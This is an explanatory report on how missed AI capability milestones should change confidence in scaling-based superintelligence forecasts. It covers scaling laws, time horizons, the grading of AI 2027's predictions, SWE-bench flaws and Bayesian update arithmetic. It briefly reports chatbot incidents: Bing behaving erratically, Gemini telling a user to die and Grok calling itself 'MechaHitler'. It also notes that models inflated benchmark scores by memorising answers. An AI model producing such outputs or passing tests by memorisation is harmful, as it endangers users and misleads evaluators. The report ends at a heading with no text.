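# How failed capability predictions should change confidence in scaling-based forecasts of superintelligence

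## What scaling-based forecasts claim and how evidence bears on them

A scaling-based forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will gain some ability, made by extending past growth in the computing power and data that companies use for training and in the efficiency of their algorithms. This report concerns forecasts of superintelligence, meaning AI that does nearly all cognitive work better than the best humans. Several of these forecasts place it only years away. Nobody can yet check such a forecast against its final date, but a forecaster who expects superintelligence in a given year must also expect earlier milestones, such as AI doing most of a company's research programming a year or two before. Each milestone is a capability with a stated test and date, and some are not reached on time. How far a missed milestone should lower confidence in the long-range forecast depends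 on exactly what the forecaster claimed and in what form.

### From computing power to superintelligence

The case for an early arrival of superintelligence is a chain of claims. Training with more computing power and better algorithms produces models that predict text with less error. Models with less error can do more useful work, such as passing exams, writing programs and carrying out longer tasks. Models that program well enough can take over the work of AI researchers. Once AI does this research, progress is so fast that superintelligence follows, on some accounts within about a year.

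Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) turned this chain into a story in *AI 2027*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds agents that are unreliable in mid-2025, make its algorithmic research 50% faster in early 2026 and come close to automating all coding in early 2027. Superintelligence arrives by early 2028, and the story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

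There is less evidence for the later claims in the chain. Hundreds of controlled training runs bear on the claim about prediction error, but nobody has observed the passage from automated research to superintelligence. Forecasters also have to decide what to extrapolate against. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that his group plots progress against "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data, rather than against calendar time, because he expects the inputs to grow unevenly. Investment and research staff cannot keep multiplying at their present rate into the 2030s, so progress per year would slow if AI had not automated much by then. If AI starts doing the research, progress per year would speed up.

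### Why error is easier to predict than skill

The error in question is the model's loss, a measure of how little probability it gave to the words that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a power law as models grow. For a model with N parameters (its adjustable numbers) and ample data,

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

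where $N_c$ is a constant. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts loss by about 5%. Their exponent for compute, 0.050, means that ten times the computing power cuts loss by about 11%. The gains are small, but they come very regularly.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the law the form most people now use:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

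Here D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), and E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, because text is never fully predictable. The other terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times the data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, with the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tasks.

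The published constants in the Chinchilla scaling law were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had made the printed constants worse. With corrected constants, the formula fitted the data well.

With those corrected constants, the formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of just over 1%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven points. The loss formula gives no way to calculate that gap. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability.

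Performance on specific tasks often does not follow a simple scaling trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data on task performance and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could completely change the trend. On some tasks, performance shows no progress and then jumps. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that on others, larger models do worse, or do worse before they do better.

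Test scores are hard to predict partly because of how tests award marks. A multiple-choice test gives credit only when the right answer is the model's top choice, so the probability of that answer can rise for a long time without changing the score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites Schaeffer and colleagues on this point. The usual prediction method is also crude. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), it assumes that average loss alone predicts the score on every task, and that each score follows an S-shaped curve.

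Still, some skills are predictable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that under controlled conditions accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute, and *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that loss tracks capability closely as long as the training data stay the same. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses tasks on which small models score near zero. It gave the models graded hints, found that accuracy then rose smoothly, and used the pattern to predict how larger models would do without hints, whereas a law fitted only to the unhinted scores predicted scores that were too high.

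These successes depend on conditions that a long-range forecaster does not have. Companies change their data and training methods from one model to the next, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats even the loss law as a local empirical model, since its slope can differ between experimental regimes. A model could also have exactly the loss the formula predicts and still miss a milestone for a particular skill.

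### Time horizon

Forecasters who want a date for automated research therefore tend to extrapolate a measure closer to the work itself than loss is. The most common is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR's researchers record how long skilled humans take over a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and test which of them an AI completes. They fit a curve of success against task length and read off the length at which the AI succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes completes 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. (The time horizon is unrelated to the forecast horizon, which is the gap between making a forecast and the date it is about.) Time horizons have grown along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, and AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls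 such a line "a great place for a forecast to start".

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used the line to date the "superhuman coder", an AI that handles any coding task in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, only much faster and more cheaply. They started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They disagreed about how long a time horizon the job would need: Jurkovic's central figure was a month and a half of work, Lifland's ten years. They also gave substantial probability both to a constant doubling time and to one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Simple arithmetic on those figures, leaving out the model's other adjustments, gives these dates:

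| Time horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | late 2028 | summer 2027 |
| 10 years of work | spring 2031 | spring 2028 |

The same measured trend therefore supports dates almost four years apart. In the right-hand column, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. Lifland accepts this deliberately. He argues on AXRP that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on its time horizon, so the curve has to bend upwards at some point. He also concedes that the shape of the bend is very hard to set, and that people disagree wildly about the time horizon needed for automated coding.

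What happens after that depends on the AI R&D progress multiplier. In the scenario, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. A high multiplier does not guarantee superintelligence. If ordinary research would reach hard limits after five to ten years, research at 100 times the speed would reach the same limits after 18 to 37 days. The argument holds only if there is enough room for improvement before those limits, and no trend line measures that room. Lifland also expects the speeds of the stages to be correlated. If coding is automated quickly, that would suggest that progress takes less compute than feared, and the remaining stages would then probably go quickly too. By the same reasoning, a late milestone should push back the forecast dates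 of all later milestones by more than the delay itself.

### What kind of forecast it is

"Superintelligence by 2027" can refer to a point date (a single year with no probability attached), a median (the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened), or a mode (the single likeliest year). Such forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates, which makes the median later than the mode. A full probability distribution covers all the dates, and forecasters often summarise it with a median and a range. In April 2025, Lifland's overall forecast for the superhuman coder had a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Someone who holds that distribution would not be very surprised if 2027 ended without a superhuman coder.

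An illustrative scenario is a detailed story told to make a possibility concrete. *AI 2027* is one, though its authors' descriptions of it make this hard to see. Their foreword calls it both their "best guess" and one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it livelier, told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to think of an "80th percentile fast scenario". Yet the scenario calls the pace of its 2027 chapters "roughly our median guess", give or take a factor of five.

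The press mostly took the AI 2027 forecast as a prediction of a specific year. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, for example, treats 2027 as a prediction that turned out too optimistic. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that the group never claimed confidence in any one year, and that several newspapers had compared its old mode with its new median, which are different statistics. The complaint is fair, although the group admits in the same post that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

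The detail in AI 2027 also makes it harder to test. Lifland points out on AXRP that a story made up of the most likely event in each month would be too uneventful. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening in any month, it probably won't happen in a given month, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. AI 2027 therefore includes specific events that its authors thought individually unlikely, and if one of them doesn't happen, that is little evidence about the rest of the scenario. The parts up to the end of 2026 are a better test because they mostly extend straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. The parts from 2027 on rely on AI speeding up its own development, which the authors described as much harder to predict.

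### Bayes' rule, and why people disagree

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for changing one's mind. In its odds form, for two rival hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and a piece of evidence E, it reads

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the probability of one hypothesis relative to the other after the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the same ratio before the evidence. The last is the Bayes factor, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

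A passenger at a bus stop thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the company has cancelled today's service. The bus is ten minutes late. This is certain to happen if the service is cancelled, but perhaps three buses in ten are this late when it is running. The Bayes factor for cancellation is therefore 1 divided by 0.3, or about 3.3, which moves the odds to 3.3 to 9, a probability of 27%. On a line where eight buses in ten are this late, the same wait is weaker evidence of cancellation, with a factor of only 1.25, and the probability rises to just 12%.

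People disagree about what late AI milestones show. Some see them as proof of hype and as evidence for the stall hypothesis, the view that current methods will stop improving, or stop mattering, before superintelligence. Others expect the same outcome, only later. Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, and gave "around 2030" as his new date, with a lot of uncertainty.

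A third group thinks the discussion focuses on the wrong errors. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, and finds that most underestimated the pace of progress. Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Results like these count against the view that progress has already stalled. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, since most of them are benchmark scores, and a high score in mathematics doesn't show whether AI can run a research programme. Todd acknowledges that AI has so far had no large effect on GDP or employment, which is what he and most other forecasters had expected.

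## Establishing that a prediction failed, and by how much

Two early checks came to different conclusions about *AI 2027*'s prediction that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer use, by mid-2025. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, written just after OpenAI announced its ChatGPT agent without mentioning OSWorld, guessed that the agent would fall short. *Checking in on AI-2027* called the prediction "remarkably accurate", because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on 29 September and a system built on GPT-5 scored 70% on 3 October.

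Much of this disagreement is about what "mid-2025" means and which scores count. The 70% score came six months after *AI 2027* was published on 3 April 2025. The forecasters allowed five months if "mid-2025" runs to the end of August, as *Checking in on AI-2027* assumed, but only three if it stops at the end of June. The 70% system also made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. If that isn't allowed, the score to use is 62%, which still falls short of the forecast.

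### The procedure

Checking a prediction in a fixed order prevents most of these arguments.

1. Find the forecaster's exact words, the date they set and the probability they gave. If they gave none, infer one from the wording and record that it is an inference.
2. Fix a test that someone who disagrees could also apply: which benchmark, how many attempts, whose systems and the last day that counts. It is best to do this before seeing the result.
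3. Check the yardstick. A benchmark can contain broken problems, models may have seen the answers in training, and a score can have little to do with the ability the forecaster had in mind.
4. Record the starting value, the predicted value and the observed value, and the delay if the milestone came late. A bare "missed" treats 62% against 65% the same as no progress at all.

Capability predictions usually don't include a probability, even though a miss counts much less against a forecaster who gave 50% than against one who was nearly certain. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found that some of Anthropic's statements about "powerful AI" used phrases like "we expect", which sounded like a probability above 50%, while others used words like "could", which sounded more like 25%.

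### How the AI Futures Project graded its scenario

In February 2026 the group behind the scenario published its own check, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each prediction with a number, it estimated a pace multiplier, where 1 means that progress kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. In its simplest form the calculation is

$$\text{pace multiplier} = \frac{\text{observed value} - \text{starting value}}{\text{predicted value} - \text{starting value}}$$

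SWE-bench Verified shows why the starting value matters. The benchmark has 500 problems from real software projects, and an AI solves one if its changes to the code pass the project's tests. *AI 2027* forecast in a footnote that agents would score 85% by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project took 72% as the starting point, and the best score it counted was 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1. Agents had therefore gained only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, about 0.19 times the predicted pace. Comparing only the final score with the forecast, 74.5% against 85%, makes the prediction look closer than it was.

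The footnote didn't say how many attempts an agent could make. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80.2% when it could make several attempts in parallel and keep the best, and its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had scored 70.3% with similar help. By those scores, agents gained 9.9 of the predicted 14.7 points, or 0.67 times the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project chose the harsher reading, which excludes scores achieved with this help, but the footnote's wording fits both readings equally well.

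The other main results were mixed:

| Measure | Predicted | Observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly ahead |
| A company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | four months late |
| 80% time horizon | a rising curve | a rising curve | 1.04 or 0.66 of the pace |
| Speed-up of AI research | a rising curve | an estimate | about 0.17 of the pace |

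Compute was mostly growing on schedule, except possibly for the largest single training run. The group's best guess was that nobody had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

The figure for research speed-up is the lowest in the table and the easiest to misread. It refers to the scenario's AI R&D progress multiplier, which nobody can observe directly. After *AI 2027* appeared, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The forecasters then decided they had overestimated the speed-up at the start of the scenario. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their original estimate for that starting point.

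For example, suppose forecasters think AI is speeding up research by 20% and predict 40% a year later. At the end of the year they estimate 22%, but they also revise the starting figure down to 5%. Measured from the original start, the speed-up grew by 2 of the predicted 20 points, or 0.10 of the predicted pace. Measured from the corrected start, it grew by 17 points, or 0.85 of that pace. At the first rate, the next 20 points would take ten years. At the second, progress is about a year behind the forecast but close to the predicted speed. The AI Futures Project used the original start, so its figure of 0.17 is a fair grade for its prediction but a poor estimate of how fast progress was moving.

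### Two curves for one time horizon

The time horizon prediction has two grades because the group's original graph contained an error. The measured 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve on that graph. It grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central curve from the April 2025 model, one of the curves that lead to a superhuman coder in March 2027.

The 0.66 grade is the better guide to how far to trust the group's published numbers, since those numbers contained the mistake. The 1.04 grade is better for judging whether AI is improving as fast as the model required, but it needs some caution because the group selected the curve behind it from many simulated ones after the fact.

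The target for the end of 2026 is even less settled. Under the April 2025 model, a world on the scenario's schedule would have an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by then. A hand-built version of the same schedule in the group's newer model puts it at about a year. The second target is about 17 times as long as the first, so a time horizon of three months in December 2026 would be well ahead of *AI 2027* under the older model and well behind it under the newer one. Anyone grading the prediction should choose which model's curve to use before looking at the data.

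*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) also disputes the measure itself. It argues that METR's tasks are tidier than real research and that forecasts built on them greatly overestimate how long a task AI can manage at work. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal figures show that the 80% time horizon on the company's own work grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario or the METR trend implies. If that is right, the grade of 1.04 means the prediction was accurate for benchmark tasks, but it is little evidence of accuracy for research. However, four months of data, mostly from one company, is not much to establish a trend, and Naam used hardly any figures from Anthropic because it had not released comparable ones.

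### Why one set of grades has several averages

The main result of the February grading was that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported this as progress toward artificial general intelligence at two-thirds of the expected speed. That overstates the result, because the figure is an average of measures that include revenue and data centres.

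The average also depends on how it is calculated. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. But seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so the AI Futures Project preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. As a simplified example, suppose all seven compute predictions were exactly 100%. The other eight would have to average 53% for the overall mean to be 75%. If compute counts as one of five equal categories, and the other four also average 53%, the result falls to about 62%.

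The group has a good reason to prefer the category average. Most of its uncertainty is about what capability a given amount of compute will produce, and seven predictions about compute can't resolve that. But weighting the categories equally can give a rough guess about research speed-up as much weight as a measured time horizon. It is safest to publish the separate grades along with any average, as the group did.

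The graders judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace. Some of these were easy. The scenario's description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when the scenario was published, as the group acknowledges. Others carried some risk, such as the correct forecast that agents acting as personal assistants would struggle to find widespread use. The scenario was clearly wrong about the leading company's lead over its rivals, which it put at three to nine months and the graders put at zero to two.

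The scenario predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically and Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". But a footnote limited the prediction to behaviour that users had not encouraged, and users were partly responsible for Grok's, so the graders left the prediction unresolved.

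### How the grade changed during 2026

In July 2026 the group added a note to its grading that put the pace closer to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate again, to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise was real. For instance, OpenAI's valuation had lagged badly in February, but by the spring valuations were close to the scenario's path.

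The set of predictions had also changed. The August graders dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, and the compute predictions for late 2025. They also split research speed-up into a public and an internal figure. Retiring old predictions is reasonable if the aim is to estimate the current pace, but it means the rise from 65 to 80 can't be read as AI speeding up by 15 points. To measure that, the graders would have to score the same predictions on both dates.

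The largest error in August was about how prominent AI would be in the public mind. The survey the forecasters had chosen showed no rise, but AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but forecasters who look for a better measure only after a miss will tend to overstate their accuracy.

AI-driven acceleration had scored worst of the measures in February, but in November it looked like the best. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the lead is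 very uncertain. The change from far behind to well ahead within nine months may reflect a real jump, but the earlier estimates may also have been poor.

### Amodei and 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He added that within a year it might be writing "essentially all of the code". Redwood Research puts the deadline for the first prediction between June and September 2025, and the deadline for the second around March 2026.

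The first claim is hard to grade, even though it has a number and a date, because Amodei didn't make clear whether he meant all the world's code or only the code at companies like his own. It is also unclear whether he was counting throwaway scripts, or code that an AI drafts and a person rewrites. He gave no probability for either claim, but he worded the 90% claim almost as a plain expectation, while in the later one he said only what "may" happen.

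Redwood Research concluded in late 2025 that Amodei's 90% claim had not come true, though it called the situation somewhat complicated. By then, AI was probably writing a majority of the code committed to Anthropic's codebase and a larger share of single-use scripts. Nobody counts all the world's code, so later figures can test the claim only if Amodei meant companies like Anthropic, which is also the interpretation most favorable to him.

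Anthropic, which sells Claude, has given two later figures. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads its programming agent Claude Code, said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code (code accepted into its shared codebase) in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The later figure is lower, so the two figures probably measure different things. The merged share is the better test because it can be counted.

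If Cherny is right, AI passed 90% by January 2026, at most ten months after the prediction. On the merged-code figure, it had apparently still not reached 90% in May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction. ("Over 80%" could include 90%, but a company that had reached 90% would be unlikely to report the lower number.) Amodei allowed six months at most, so the delay for Anthropic's own code was about four months on the loosest measure and more than eight on the stricter one. Dividing those six months by the time it took gives a pace of about 0.6 on the first measure and less than 0.43 on the second.

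This fits a rule of thumb from Todd, who found that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted pretty well.

Redwood Research argues that the share of lines of code written by AI has no clear relationship to how much useful work gets done. When AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's committed code, employees there reported that it made them only 20% to 40% faster. AI can write the easy lines while people spend their time deciding what to build, checking the results and waiting for experiments. So even if Amodei's prediction had come true on time, it would have been weak evidence that AI was about to take over research, and the delay is similarly weak evidence against it.

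### Whether flawed problems excuse the SWE-bench miss

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* and Epoch AI's page on the benchmark cover the audit. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. A forecaster who had predicted a score of 85% that models didn't reach could reasonably ask whether the benchmark caused the miss.

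The audit gives enough information to check. The 138 problems are 27.6% of the 500, and 59.4% of 138 is 82. If no model could ever pass those 82, the highest possible score would be

$$\frac{500 - 82}{500} = 83.6\%$$

If flawed problems capped the achievable score at 83.6%, the prediction of 85% was 1.4 points above the ceiling. The best graded score was 74.5%, which is 10.5 points below the prediction and 9.1 below the ceiling. Flawed problems would therefore explain about an eighth of the shortfall.

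Removing the flawed problems altogether would not show that the forecast was right, because it raises the starting score as well as the final one. Solving 74.5% of the full set would mean solving about 89% of the 418 sound problems, which is above the 85% target. But the starting score would also rise, from 72% to 86%, so by that measure agents had passed the target before the forecasters set it. The forecasters predicted a large gain, and the gain was small on either scale. With the target lowered to 83.6%, agents made 2.5 of a possible 11.6 points, a pace of 0.22 instead of 0.19.

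The ceiling excuse works better for a different forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median respondent to an AI Digest survey expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and that the actual score was 80.9%. A hard limit at 83.6% would account for 4.4 points of that 7.1-point miss.

Later models still exceeded the 83.6% limit, which required passing some of the problems with flawed tests. A model can pass such a test if it happens to write its solution in the form the test requires, or if it has memorized the original solution. OpenAI's auditors found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so the higher scores are doubtful evidence of skill. METR found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests, which is a separate flaw that also inflates scores.

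The mid-2025 prediction therefore still counts as a miss, and a large one if agents get a single attempt. It was off by at least several months, since the best score was about four points short of 85% at the end of 2025. Later scores don't reliably show when the prediction came true, because a model that crossed 85% in 2026 may have done so partly from memory.

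## Calculating the update from a missed milestone

How far a miss should lower confidence in a forecast depends on two probabilities. Call p the probability that the hypothesis under test gave to the milestone, and q the probability that a rival hypothesis gave it. A hypothesis that gave the milestone a chance of p gave a miss a chance of 1 − p, so the Bayes factor of a miss is

$$\frac{P(\text{miss} \mid \text{hypothesis})}{P(\text{miss} \mid \text{rival})} = \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

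If the hypothesis implied a 50% chance of reaching the milestone and its rival implied 10%, a miss multiplies the odds of the hypothesis against the rival by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. If the hypothesis implied a 90% chance instead, the factor is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Someone who began with even odds would end with 36% on the hypothesis in the first case and 10% in the second.

Arguments about a miss often leave out q, the probability the rival view gave the milestone. If both views gave it 50%, a miss favors neither, because it was equally likely under both. The update also depends on what probability the forecaster's wording meant. If "AI could do this by June" meant 25%, a miss multiplies the odds on the scaling view by only 0.83 against the rival that gave 10%, which lowers confidence from 50% to about 45%.

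### Hits, misses and near misses

The factor for a hit is p divided by q, which is usually not the reciprocal of the factor for a miss. Each calculation in the table starts from even odds.

| Hypothesis gave | Rival gave | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 83% (factor 5) | 36% (factor 0.56) |
| 90% | 10% | 90% (factor 9) | 10% (factor 0.11) |
| 99% | 60% | 62% (factor 1.65) | 2% (factor 0.025) |

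In the top row, the milestone was unlikely overall, so a hit is more surprising than a miss and changes belief more. In the bottom row, both sides expected a hit, so only a miss would change belief much. A hit and a miss carry equal weight only when p and q add up to 100%, as in the middle row.

Before the outcome is known, the expected change in belief is zero. In the top row, the overall chance of a hit is 30%, halfway between 50% and 10%. A 30% chance of ending at 83% and a 70% chance of ending at 36% average to the original 50%. Forecasters call this conservation of expected evidence. It rules out the common habit of counting a hit as support for short timelines but ignoring a miss. The miss has to count as evidence against them, though perhaps much weaker evidence.

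When the milestone is a score, the size of the shortfall can change the direction of the update. Suppose the milestone is 65% on some benchmark. A fast forecast gives a 50% chance of reaching it, a 40% chance of a score between 55% and 65%, and a 10% chance of a lower score. A slow forecast gives these outcomes 10%, 30% and 60%. Knowing only that AI missed the target multiplies the odds of the fast forecast over the slow one by 0.5 divided by 0.9, or 0.56. But if the score was 62%, the factor is 0.4 divided by 0.3, or 1.33, so the near miss is mild evidence for the fast forecast. If the score was 40%, the factor is 0.1 divided by 0.6, or 0.17.

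### Three hypotheses at once

Two hypotheses are rarely enough, because a miss can mean either that progress is slower than forecast or that it is stopping. Consider three:

- Fast: superintelligence arrives within a few years.
- Steady: current methods keep improving, but it takes much longer.
- Stall: current methods never reach superintelligence.

As before, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the observed outcome under that hypothesis, then divides each product by the total of the products so that the results add up to 100%.

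| | Fast | Steady | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of reaching the milestone | 70% | 30% | 5% |
| Posterior after a miss | 14% | 56% | 30% |
| Posterior after a hit | 57% | 40% | 3% |

For the miss, the products are 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 and 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. Dividing each by their sum, 0.63, gives the posteriors.

A miss halves the probability of the fast hypothesis, and most of the lost probability goes to the stall hypothesis. Steady progress is still the most likely explanation, by nearly two to one over a stall, so a miss doesn't prove that AI has hit a wall. A hit would change the probability of a stall more than a miss does, cutting it from 20% to 3%, while a miss raises it only to 30%.

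A forecast also requires a probability of superintelligence by some date under each hypothesis. If the probability by 2030 is 60% under fast progress, 10% under steady progress and zero under a stall, the overall probability starts at 23%. A miss lowers it to 14% and a hit raises it to 38%. The same miss would give a different result with different priors, and several milestones that depend on the same cause can't each count as a full update.

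### Making Anthropic's prediction testable

These examples use invented probabilities. Real forecasters seldom publish the probabilities needed for this calculation, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did so in November 2025 when he analysed a prediction by Anthropic. In recommendations to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic had predicted that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It described this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and often calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

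Greenblatt turned that description into three abilities. Powerful AI could do all or virtually all AI research and development (R&D) without human help. It could do the same for the scientific research that can be done remotely at any given company, in most relevant fields. And it could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He proposed calling the prediction clearly false if AI obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027, a generous reading of "early 2027".

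Its probability was harder to determine because Anthropic's wording had varied. Amodei's original essay said powerful AI might come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Redwood Research used 50% as a working assumption. Greenblatt's own estimate was about 6%.

Waiting until mid-2027 to check the forecast would be too late to be much use, and Anthropic had published hardly any predictions for earlier dates. Greenblatt therefore worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027, assuming fairly smooth progress. He took the sequence of events from *AI 2027*, in which AI of about this level appears in September 2027. He estimated that the real world in October 2025 had reached the point the scenario describes for June 2025. This left 17 months for 27 months of the scenario's events, so he compressed the schedule to about 60% of its length.

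In the resulting timeline, AI made research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times as fast by June and about five times as fast by September. By December, AI could do all or nearly all research engineering itself. Here, a fivefold speed-up means that AI is as useful to the company as if every engineer did everything, including meetings, five times as fast.

Greenblatt expected the year to go three to four times more slowly than that. His median for the end of 2026 was a speed-up of 1.75, with AI typically completing tasks that take an engineer nearly a day, which is roughly the level the fast path reached in March. He relied mainly on METR's time horizon trend, which then pointed to 16 hours at a 50% success rate by the end of 2026. He also doubted that faster engineering would speed up everything else, and estimated that engineers working ten times as fast might make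 AI progress only about 70% faster.

### Stating the updates in advance

Greenblatt wrote down how various results would change his forecasts. If progress stayed on the fast path until June 2026, with engineers working about three times as fast and AI usually completing multi-week tasks, his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 would rise from 6% to perhaps 15%. His median date for full automation of AI R&D would move earlier, to around mid-2029.

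The change from 6% to 15% implies a Bayes factor:

$$\frac{0.15/0.85}{0.06/0.94} \approx 2.8$$

He was in effect treating that result as nearly three times as likely in a world where powerful AI was coming by early 2027 as in one where it wasn't. This is a modest factor for such a dramatic result, but much would still have to happen between June and the following spring. He thought full automation of engineering might come a year or more before powerful AI.

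The same numbers limit how much a miss could matter. If M is reaching the June milestone and H is powerful AI by early 2027, conservation of expected evidence requires

$$P(H \mid \text{not } M) = \frac{P(H) - P(M)\,P(H \mid M)}{1 - P(M)}$$

If he gave the fast path a 10% chance of holding to June, which is plausible given his expectations, a miss would lower his 6% to 5%. If he gave it a 20% chance, a miss would lower the 6% to just under 4%. A single missed milestone would hardly have changed his view, because he already expected one.

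This also explains why Greenblatt didn't move his timelines immediately, even though, according to Redwood Research's post, they would probably be somewhat later at the end of 2026 than at the start. He said the possible updates were lopsided. With the 10% figure, he had a 90% chance of losing one percentage point and a 10% chance of gaining nine, so a small decrease was likely even though the average change was zero.

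He also considered an outcome between the two paths, with progress faster than he expected but slower than Anthropic expected. That should shorten his timelines and lengthen Anthropic's. These opposite updates would bring the two sides closer together, though people who disagree sometimes take such updates as a sign of bad faith.

### What 2026 brought

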